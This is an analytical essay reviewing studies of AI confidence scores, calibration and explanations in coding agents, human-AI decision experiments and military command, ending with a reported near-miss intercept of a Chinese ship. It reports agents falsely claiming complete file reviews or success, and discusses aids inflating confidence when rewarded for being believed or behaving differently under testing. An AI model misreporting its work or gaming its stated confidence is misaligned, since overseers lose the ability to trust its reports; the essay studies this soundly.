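Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by searching, running programs and editing files. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether such agents can predict their own success. It used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection whose tasks typically require changes to several files.

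For each model, one copy did the task and other copies estimated its chance of success. One copy made its estimate before the work began, from the task and the existing code. Others looked at the work a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and another reviewed the finished change. The reviewers could read the files but could not run the tests that would decide whether the change worked. In another version, the reviewer had to look for bugs before estimating.

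| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and seeing the finished work did not help them identify failures. Estimates made beforehand were slightly better at identifying failures for every model, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that plausible code raises the reviewer's confidence. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the copy of the model that made its estimate beforehand gave a 45% chance of success because the right name for a setting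 would be hard to find. The reviewer saw tidy code and gave 82%, but the code failed.

Claude's confidence usually fell as it worked. Its average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its real success rate. But confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so the drop poorly predicted which attempts would fail.

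Rescaling the scores with Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. Their AUROC was still 0.58, so most of the rescaled scores must have been close to 35%, the model's overall success rate. Like Aid A's scores, they were little help in choosing which changes to check.

Other studies of agents report similar overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting. The estimates were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large open model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. Unlike broken code, a bad business decision produced no error message. The paper suggests that training on programming tasks teaches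 agents to treat a task as complete once the code runs.

The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on a related skill, estimating how long their own work would take or had taken. They mostly overestimated how long the work would take. When the researchers removed time information from the record of a finished run, the typical error in estimates of elapsed time nearly doubled for Fable and more than doubled for Astra, so the models had been relying heavily on that written evidence. Neither study measured how well Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 predicts its own success. Any new test should report AUROC as well as the gap between forecast and result.

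### When confidence becomes informative

A warning is most useful early in a long task, before the agent has wasted hours or changed something important. In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues measured how early a warning is possible. They tested Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 on difficult research questions, most of which required many web searches, and asked each model for a confidence score at every step.

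Halfway through a task, the stated scores had an average AUROC of about 0.60, and no other measure did better. At 90% of the way through, every measure was still below 0.70. At the last step, the AUROC of the stated scores rose to 0.85. This seems to happen because agents often switch to a new line of search, so an early score applies to a plan they later abandon. One agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it opened the right page.

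The final scores were still too high, averaging 65%, but ranking attempts by score was useful. Of the attempts with a final score below 80%, 95% had failed, though these accounted for only 46% of all failures. Restarting the task after a low final score worked better than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dipped. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions limit what an agent can do later, the three tested models' scores were more informative halfway through, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78.

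These results are far better than those of Kaddour and colleagues. The models and tasks differed, and so did the evidence available to the agents. A research agent can check whether a page fits every clue, and a command-line agent receives the results of its commands, but the code reviewers could not run the tests. Stated confidence may be most useful when the agent has received some external feedback.

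Developers can also estimate confidence without asking the model. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the token probabilities across an agent's whole run, including how they changed from step to step. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the statistical model had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence. On a much harder set of expert questions, it cut the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. The method needs past runs with known outcomes and access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

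Another approach is to train agents to make better forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks, and used the Brier score to reward confidence that matched the final outcome. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that drop came from learning that success was rare, but the AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The training did not reduce the number of tasks solved.

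Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. On the household tasks, training did not clearly improve the agent's ability to tell these attempts apart. The agent had learned which tasks it would probably fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. In a second set of text-based games, it got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the whole game. A score that reflects only task difficulty can help a manager decide which tasks to give the agent, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether to trust a particular result.

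### The independence objection

When a model judges its own answer, it uses the same process that produced the answer, so it can miss its own mistakes. Suppose an aid identifies a building as an ammunition depot because it treats an old record as current. If it still treats the record as current when asked how sure it is, that error will also raise its confidence score.

Suppose an aid relies on a premise that is true in 900 of 1,000 cases. The aid is right 98% of the time when the premise is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If its confidence score is calculated as if the premise were always true, the score will be 98% in every case. Of the aid's 108 errors, 90 will come from the false premise. Recalibrating the score to 89%, the aid's overall accuracy, would not distinguish the cases where the premise is false from the rest.

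Asking the model several times does not solve this, because it can repeat the same mistake. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, one model repeated its original answer in all three further attempts for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight. Different models can also share a mistake. For 87% of the tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three coding models agreed before starting work on whether they would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

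A reviewer from another company is not necessarily stricter. On 25 of the tasks, Gemini gave GPT's code an average 91% chance of success and its own code 72%. GPT gave its own code 74% and Gemini's 51%, though GPT's code also succeeded more often across the full set of tasks.

The best reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, it is hard to find two large primes whose product is a given number, but easy to multiply them to check. Gemma's assessment of its answers is partly independent of their fluency, which makes this reply more plausible because the model can draw on different information when it judges an answer.

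Kaddour and colleagues found some evidence that prompting a model to look for bugs helps its confidence distinguish changes that fail from changes that succeed. In a task for the website OpenLibrary, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. For Claude, the prompt lowered confidence by 16 percentage points on failed changes and 8 on successful ones, and for Gemini by 18 and 5, but neither model's gap between failed and successful changes was statistically significant. For GPT, confidence fell by about the same amount on both, so the prompt didn't help it tell them apart.

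A second look helps if it brings in something the first attempt did not rely on, such as a test, another document or a deliberate search for faults, but it helps little if the reviewer has only the same material. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read finished data analyses and estimated how often repeating them with slightly different choices would give a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the true rates when the data contained a real effect, but only 0.18 when there was no effect, which was when a warning was most needed.

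### When a system gains from being believed

The errors described so far could all occur without any intent to mislead. A stated score is even weaker evidence if the system has an incentive to be believed or to mislead. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an aid is right 60% of the time. If it reports high confidence for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, a high score raises the chance that an answer is right to about 86%. If it reports high confidence for 95% of both, the chance remains 60%. If it reports high confidence more often when it is wrong, a high score should make the user trust the answer less.

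No one has to intend this for it to happen. Suppose developers train an aid with the Brier score but also reward it when users accept its recommendations, and that acceptance rises with the stated confidence *q*. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the bonus is *b* × *q*, the part of the expected reward that depends on *q* is

*bq* − (*q* − *p*)²,

which is largest when *q* = *p* + *b*/2. With a bonus of 0.4, an aid with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 80%, and any chance of 80% or more becomes 100%.

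If the bonus is the same in every case, a developer can measure the exaggeration and correct most of it. This doesn't work if the bonus varies between recommendations, because a stated confidence of 80% may then correspond to different chances of being right. Testing also won't reveal the problem if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. In such cases, a user needs evidence that the system does not control, such as the results of earlier recommendations or a check by someone with no stake in the answer.

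### Whether the model's own explanations are better

An explanation written by the same model has the same problems, because it comes from the same process, it can repeat the same false premise, and training can reward it for sounding convincing. Models' accounts of their own work are often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had done. The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of the runs. In 80% of those runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

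These reports described actions, not the reasons for a conclusion, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations. They do show that people can check an account in words, which is an advantage. The researchers caught the false claims by looking at which files the agents had opened. By contrast, a single wrong conclusion does not show that a score of 92% was false, since 8% of conclusions with a calibrated score of 92% are wrong.

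The two reviews of the OpenLibrary change show the difference. The confident reviewer explained that the new line matched how the program handled similar fields, which sounded sensible but missed the fault. The other reviewer named the function that would leave out the field. A programmer could open that function and check the claim without trusting either the 85% or the 25%.

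## How people use confidence scores and explanations

Even a reliable confidence score protects users from an aid's errors only if they check or overrule the aid when the score is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested whether people do this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether a person in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40. In each case they gave their own answer, saw information from a model, and decided whether to submit their own answer or the model's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

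Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated, and they drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%. People who saw the scores switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was high, especially above 80%, while the others switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its answer.

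Another nine people saw an explanation instead of a score, a bar chart showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. They did not switch more often when the model was more confident, and they switched about as often as people who saw only the prediction. Groups of nine were large enough to detect the effect of the scores, but could easily have missed a small benefit of explanations.

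Confidence scores helped participants match their trust in the model to the case, but neither scores nor explanations significantly changed the accuracy of the answers they submitted. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time.

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

When a person and an aid disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the person is less accurate than the aid on cases with a given confidence score, the aid must be right in most of their disagreements about those cases. In the income task, people were less accurate than the model in every confidence band. Overruling its least confident predictions usually meant replacing an unreliable answer with a slightly less reliable one. In the high bands, people seldom disagreed with the model, so they had little to gain from trusting it more.

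To benefit from a low score, the user must have information that the aid lacks. Suppose an officer makes her own decisions on the 200 cases that Aid B scores at 58%. If she is right on half of them, the number of right decisions per 1,000 falls from 900 to 884. If she knows the district well and is right on 80%, it rises to 944. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give people such an advantage by withholding marital status from one version of the model and telling participants so. This made no clear difference, but the model lost only about one percentage point of accuracy without it, so the advantage was small.

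A similar experiment in *Why not both?* (2025) did find an improvement. Its 112 participants (120 according to the abstract) predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000. They saw one of four displays: the model's prediction alone, the prediction plus its probability, those two plus the model's success rate for each kind of answer, or all three plus an explanation. The cases included equal numbers that people found easy and hard, and equal numbers on which the model's confidence was high and low. Adding the probability alone raised accuracy, mainly where the participant was unsure and the model's confidence was high. Explanations added no clear gain in accuracy, but they helped people identify which facts influenced the model and predict what it would do.

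The gain in that experiment came mostly from people accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice. That is a real benefit, but to replace an explanation, a score would also have to warn people when the advice is bad. *Why not both?* also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people worked with a model about as accurate as they were. When people saw the model's confidence, the two together did better than either did alone, and adding explanations brought no further improvement.

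More agreement with an accurate aid can also look like better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right on 75% of trials by design. People rightly followed or rightly overruled it on 61.8% of trials with a single overall recommendation, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input. But agreeing with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have produced almost exactly the same pattern. Accepting ten more of its answers at random would have added 7.5 right decisions and 2.5 wrong ones on average.

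Lai and Tan's earlier study of deception detection shows the same thing more strongly. Participants were right 51% of the time and the model 87%, so anything that increased agreement with the model improved accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy point out that explanations made participants more willing to accept the model's answers, both right and wrong. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore warns against using agreement alone as evidence of good reliance.

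### What happens when the score is misleading

People do not seem to notice when they should stop following a confidence score. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. They could then change their answer. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people had solved about 26% of the puzzles on their own.

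The researchers call a label calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the usual sense. Every participant saw both kinds of label on different puzzles.

| | Label matched the advice (8 puzzles) | Label misled (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
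| Tendency to drop a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Tendency to keep a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows are ratios based on odds, where 1 means that people made the mistake as often as they avoided it. The largest effect of the misleading labels was therefore to make people reject correct advice that came with low confidence.

The label was right on eight of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label and wrong on the other seven, so it was almost useless as a guide, yet people kept following it. They also rated advice as more useful when its label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the label matched the advice affected their ratings much less (2.21 against 2.09). Part of the 18-point difference in gains may come from the puzzles, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same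 order.

A milder distortion of the confidence score also does harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 26% of the people with the overconfident version recognised that it was overconfident. People in this group adopted more wrong advice than those with the calibrated version, and their accuracy improved less over the next 30 photographs.

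The researchers repeated the experiment with another 126 people and told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned whether their answer was right after each practice photograph, and were told the overall performance when practice ended. The table compares the groups that used the overconfident AI. The misuse rate measures how much people adopted wrong advice, and the disuse rate measures how much they rejected correct advice.

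| | Not told | Told, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse rate | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Disuse rate | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

A warning that the AI's confidence scores were inflated helped people notice the problem and adopt less wrong advice. But they also rejected more right advice, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. They lost trust in the AI's answers, even though these were as accurate as before. They knew the scores were too high but not by how much, so they couldn't work out the correct ones. Users of the calibrated AI gained about 12 points in both experiments. A developer who knows that an aid is overconfident would do better to recalibrate it than to add a warning.

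Users don't always follow a confident aid. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people's judgments differed more from an AI's as it became more confident that someone was lying. In the condition with low AI accuracy, the average difference was about 6 points when the AI was undecided, 40 when it was very confident that the person was lying, and 23 when it was very confident that the person was truthful. A more extreme judgment leaves more room to disagree, so some increase is expected, but this doesn't explain why people resisted accusations more than judgments of truthfulness.

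Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who found that making an AI appear more confident than it should be can sometimes improve users' decisions, because people interpret probabilities poorly. The exaggeration would have to suit the users and the task, and anyone who took the number literally would misjudge the risk.

### What readers take from a language model's prose

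*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely people's confidence in a language model's answers matches the model's internal confidence when they read only its prose. The 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions from MMLU and TriviaQA to cover a wide range of model confidence.

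Readers given the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations typically had 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were sensibly less confident when they saw wording such as "I am not sure". But longer explanations also made them more confident, without helping them recognise errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for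 the shortest version, a difference that could be due to chance. Both are low partly because the researchers varied the wording independently of what the model knew.

To estimate the benefit of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses in which the expressed confidence matched the internal probability. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, however, their own answers did not become more accurate. Few participants had specialist knowledge, and 82% of the answers they gave agreed with the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. As in the income task, people could recognise doubtful answers but could not improve on them.

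These models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. Two studies from 2026 nevertheless found related problems with explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they read explanations of an AI's predictions, but they were no more accurate than with the predictions alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People in that study were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

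### When a calibrated score conflicts with the user's own confidence

A user usually has her own opinion before she sees the score, and she must combine the two. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a perfectly calibrated score can make it impossible for a sensible user to combine them well. They assume that higher confidence, whether hers or the aid's, never makes her less willing to act. For example, if she would treat a building as a depot when the aid's score is 40%, she would also do so at 60% if her own confidence were the same.

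Suppose an aid reports the chance that each of 400 buildings is an ammunition depot, and an officer has separately judged each one as doubtful or likely. The invented figures below show how many really are depots.

| | Officer doubtful | Officer thinks it likely | All buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 40% | 5 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Score of 60% | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 |

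The score is perfectly calibrated, and the officer's judgment is also slightly informative, since 52.5% of the buildings she thinks likely are depots, compared with 47.5% of those she doubts. But a high score combined with a favourable opinion is a bad sign. This could happen if both were based on trucks parked outside, which often belong to private firms. If only the officer thinks a building is likely to be a depot, she may have a good local informant, and if only the aid gives it a high score, the aid may have detected earthworks that she can't see.

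The best policy is to treat a building as a depot when exactly one of them rates it as likely to be one, which is right for 330 of the 400 buildings. An officer who treats higher confidence as a stronger reason can't follow that policy. Her best option is to treat a building as a depot when at least one of them rates it as likely, which is right for 290.

The theorem assumes that the officer doesn't know how the two opinions interact, because an officer who had seen the table could rationally break the rule. This assumption is realistic when a display shows only a score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also found support for it in existing data on 471 people, whose confidence in an outcome rose steadily with the AI's score, whatever they had thought beforehand.

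The proposed remedy is a property called human alignment. A score is aligned if the real chance of the outcome never falls when the user's confidence, the aid's score or both go up. A developer can achieve this by multicalibrating the scores within groups defined by the user's confidence. In the example, the aid would ask the officer for her opinion first and then report 5%, 75%, 90% or 30%. She could act on any score above 50% and get all 330 right. However, she must record an opinion every time, and the developer needs enough labelled cases for each level of her confidence.

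The data on the 471 people came from four tasks: identifying art periods, sarcasm, cities and high earners. In all four, people made better predictions with the AI's help than alone. They did better than the AI alone only when identifying cities, the task where the AI's confidence scores were best aligned with their own confidence. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

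*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a later experiment by the same researchers. The 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment between the AI's confidence and the participants' own by choosing which cards people saw. When participants' first guess was not the best one available, they ended with the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the badly aligned group.

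That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers changed people's own evidence along with the alignment. In a cleaner test, they kept the misleading selection of cards and adjusted only the AI's scores to fit people's confidence. The largest violation of alignment fell from 20 to 12 percentage points, but participants made the best guess only about 2 points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong among people who had started with the best guess and weak among those who had not. Better alignment might help more.

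### Performance on similar past cases

An aid could also show how well it performed on similar past cases. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw on a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Showing people its performance on similar past cases improved their decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. The information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

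Unlike overall accuracy, performance on similar cases can vary from case to case, and it is based on recorded outcomes rather than the aid's own estimate. Aid B's operator would have this information if the display showed, beside the 98%, that 24 of the new sensor's 40 high-scoring detections were right.

Someone still has to decide which cases count as similar, which is the reference-class problem. If the aid chooses them by its own internal features, it may match an unfamiliar vehicle with familiar ones and report an excellent record. The operator needs to see the number of cases as well as the percentage. For a truly new situation, the display should show that there are no similar cases.

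Participants in the study made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how far to trust a system by seeing how it performs, not by having it explained. That is a reason to show users evidence of a model's reliability rather than describe how it works.

### Explaining why the aid is unsure

Researchers usually test explanations of the aid's answer, but an aid can also explain its uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that treats a poor reconstruction of the input as a sign of uncertainty, as some detectors of unfamiliar images do. The method gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most to the prediction, and reports how much each part contributed to the uncertainty.

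Breaking down a model's uncertainty by input can point to a specific question to ask. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with a total uncertainty of 0.916. The largest contribution to that uncertainty, 0.48, came from the entry recording that he smoked. An oncologist responded that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did.

The researchers also tested the method on five medical experts, who each looked at nine images of blood cells. The model's predictions were right with low uncertainty for three images, wrong with high uncertainty for three, and wrong with low uncertainty for three. The experts first saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and said how much they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty and said whether their confidence had changed.

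With the score alone, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After they saw the explanation, their confidence tended to rise for right predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the score alone would not alert someone to the error. In four responses to those cases, the explanation made an expert more confident in the wrong answer because the uncertainty it described matched the expert's own.

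Wang and colleagues conclude that their explanations were better than uncertainty scores alone, but the evidence is weak. The experts reported changes in confidence and did not make new diagnoses. No group took a second look without an explanation, so the extra time could have caused some of the change.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) made a larger comparison, with about 200 people, and found no such benefit. Participants saw an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 with the uncertainty explanation, 5.70 with the verdict explanation and 5.78 with neither. Their ratings of how much they relied on the AI did not differ significantly. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they did pay attention to it.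 These self-reports don't show whether either kind of explanation helped people find something to check. The oncologist's response suggests that an explanation of uncertainty would be most useful for that purpose, so a better test would let participants order another scan or ask for a missing fact.

### What these experiments leave untested

Many of the experiments asked people to answer before they saw the advice. This lets researchers measure who changed their mind, but in practice an operator may see the recommendation first. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements with 300 people, who judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The simulated AI was wrong about four of the students. In this task, answering first made people accept more of the wrong advice. Explanations increased trust only among people who had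 answered first. Results from one arrangement may not apply to the other.

The studies also largely lack time pressure. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy made participants wait ten seconds before they could submit a prediction. People under pressure might attend only to the score because it is quick to read, or ignore it and accept whatever the aid recommends. Participants in that experiment also risked only a few cents, and every mistake cost the same, so it could not show whether people would demand more certainty when one kind of mistake was a hundred times worse than another. Li and colleagues caution that people may be more conservative in medical and military settings, where scores that don't match the aid's accuracy could also do more harm.

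In the income, puzzle and photograph tasks, people also worked alone and could overrule the aid without having to justify their decision to anyone. An analyst whose superior has already accepted a recommendation may find it harder to act on a low score, and a specific reason might then be easier to defend than a number. None of the three experiments tested this. The aid also could not refer doubtful cases to the user, so the experiments provide no evidence about how people treat the answers of an aid that sometimes abstains.

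The models in these tasks, simulated or real, also made far more errors than an aid that an organisation would trust with serious decisions. They were wrong on 25% to 50% of cases, so people had frequent reminders to be careful. If an aid made one error in 1,000 cases, a participant who judged 40 cases would have only about a 4% chance of encountering one. All 72 participants in the income experiment would together have encountered about three. An experiment of that size could not measure whether a score helps people catch such rare errors. Someone who has seen hundreds of right answers in a row may also have stopped looking at the score before a wrong one appears.

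## Confidence scores in military command decisions

Confidence scores are harder to test in military command than in the laboratory, and relying on a bad one does more harm. In laboratory studies of how people rely on decision aids, the researchers know the right answer to every case, and a mistake costs the participant a few cents at most. A military commander may never learn whether an aid was right, and acting on a wrong recommendation can kill people or start a war.

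### What makes command a hard setting

Armed forces have few cases with known outcomes. Suppose a navy boards 20 ships that an aid scored above 90% and finds that the aid was right about 18 of them. The aid's long-run accuracy on such ships could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The navy also learns nothing about the ships it left alone, so it can't tell whether their low scores were justified.

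High stakes make this shortage of test cases worse. If striking the wrong building is 1,000 times as bad as the delay from checking a target, then under Chow's rule a commander should check the target whenever the aid's chance of being right is below 99.9%. To show with 95% confidence that a group of outputs is at least 99.9% accurate, testers would need almost 3,000 cases in a row without an error.

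The enemy can also influence the aid's inputs. Suppose 95 of every 100 vehicles that an aid scores at 95% are real missile launchers. If the enemy puts out 90 decoys that the aid also scores at 95%, only 95 of the 190 objects with that score, or 50%, are real. A developer could correct the score if she knew how many decoys there were, but the enemy is trying to hide that number. An enemy who knew the cut-off below which cases are referred to a person could also overload the reviewers by putting out ambiguous objects that score just below it.

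Conditions in a war change quickly, even without deception. Labelling fifty new cases can restore much of a score's calibration after a change, but conditions may change again before the labelling is done.

Lack of time is the best argument for using scores. On the first day of the US war with Iran in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude model, running in the Maven targeting platform, suggested roughly 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If a proper check took 30 minutes per target, checking them all would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working for 24 hours straight. Those people could use scores to decide which targets to check first, if the worst errors had low scores.

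### Plans with no right answer

It may be unclear what would make a military plan right. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is a good basis for trusting a system that identifies vehicles, because someone can in principle check its answers and retrain it. He considers it a poor basis for trusting a system that writes plans or predicts what an enemy intends. The outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and one based on a meaningless correlation can succeed. Pfaff borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution.

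A confidence score for a plan could mean several things. An aid might give a plan a 99% chance of being feasible, a 40% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of being the best of three options. These figures are consistent, but a commander who saw only "90%" might take it as the chance of success. Some are also easier to test than others. Staff can check feasibility before the operation, and they can compare predicted success with results if there are enough similar operations. They can't check directly whether the plan was the best one, because they never see what the other two plans would have achieved.

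Pfaff proposes assessing how well the whole team of people and machines fits its environment: whether it notices relevant information, finds plausible explanations and revises them as events unfold. That may be a good way to design a headquarters, but it gives a commander little warning that a particular plan is flawed. Mysteries also contain puzzles with right answers, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel, and a forecast that the enemy will leave a town by Friday can be given a Brier score once Friday has passed. Pfaff's objection therefore applies much more strongly to a single score for a whole plan than to scores for the facts and forecasts in it.

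In DASH-2, a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI tools produced plans with checkable errors. The task was to work out how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who described the results, said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

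The general did not say how many plans were unworkable, and the article mentions no confidence scores. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and the general expected later versions to make fewer errors. The Air Force said AI had made planning seven times as fast in an earlier exercise, DASH-1, without adding mistakes.

A confidence score might not have revealed the sensor error. A tool that ignored the weather when choosing the sensor would probably ignore it again when estimating whether the plan would work. Ordinary software could check each sensor against the forecast. A planner could also catch the error if the plan listed its assumptions, such as clear skies.

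Checking also uses up some of the time the tools save. Suppose a planner needs five minutes to check a plan, and five of the ten plans are workable. Checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human staff took to write theirs. If she checked them in random order, she would find a workable one in about nine minutes on average. A score that put the workable plans first would cut this to five minutes, but she would still have to check the plan she meant to use.

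### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Schuler's summary of CNN's account (2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*), an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write up the result in the usual format of an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more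 closely at the intelligence, discovered the error and stopped the operation.

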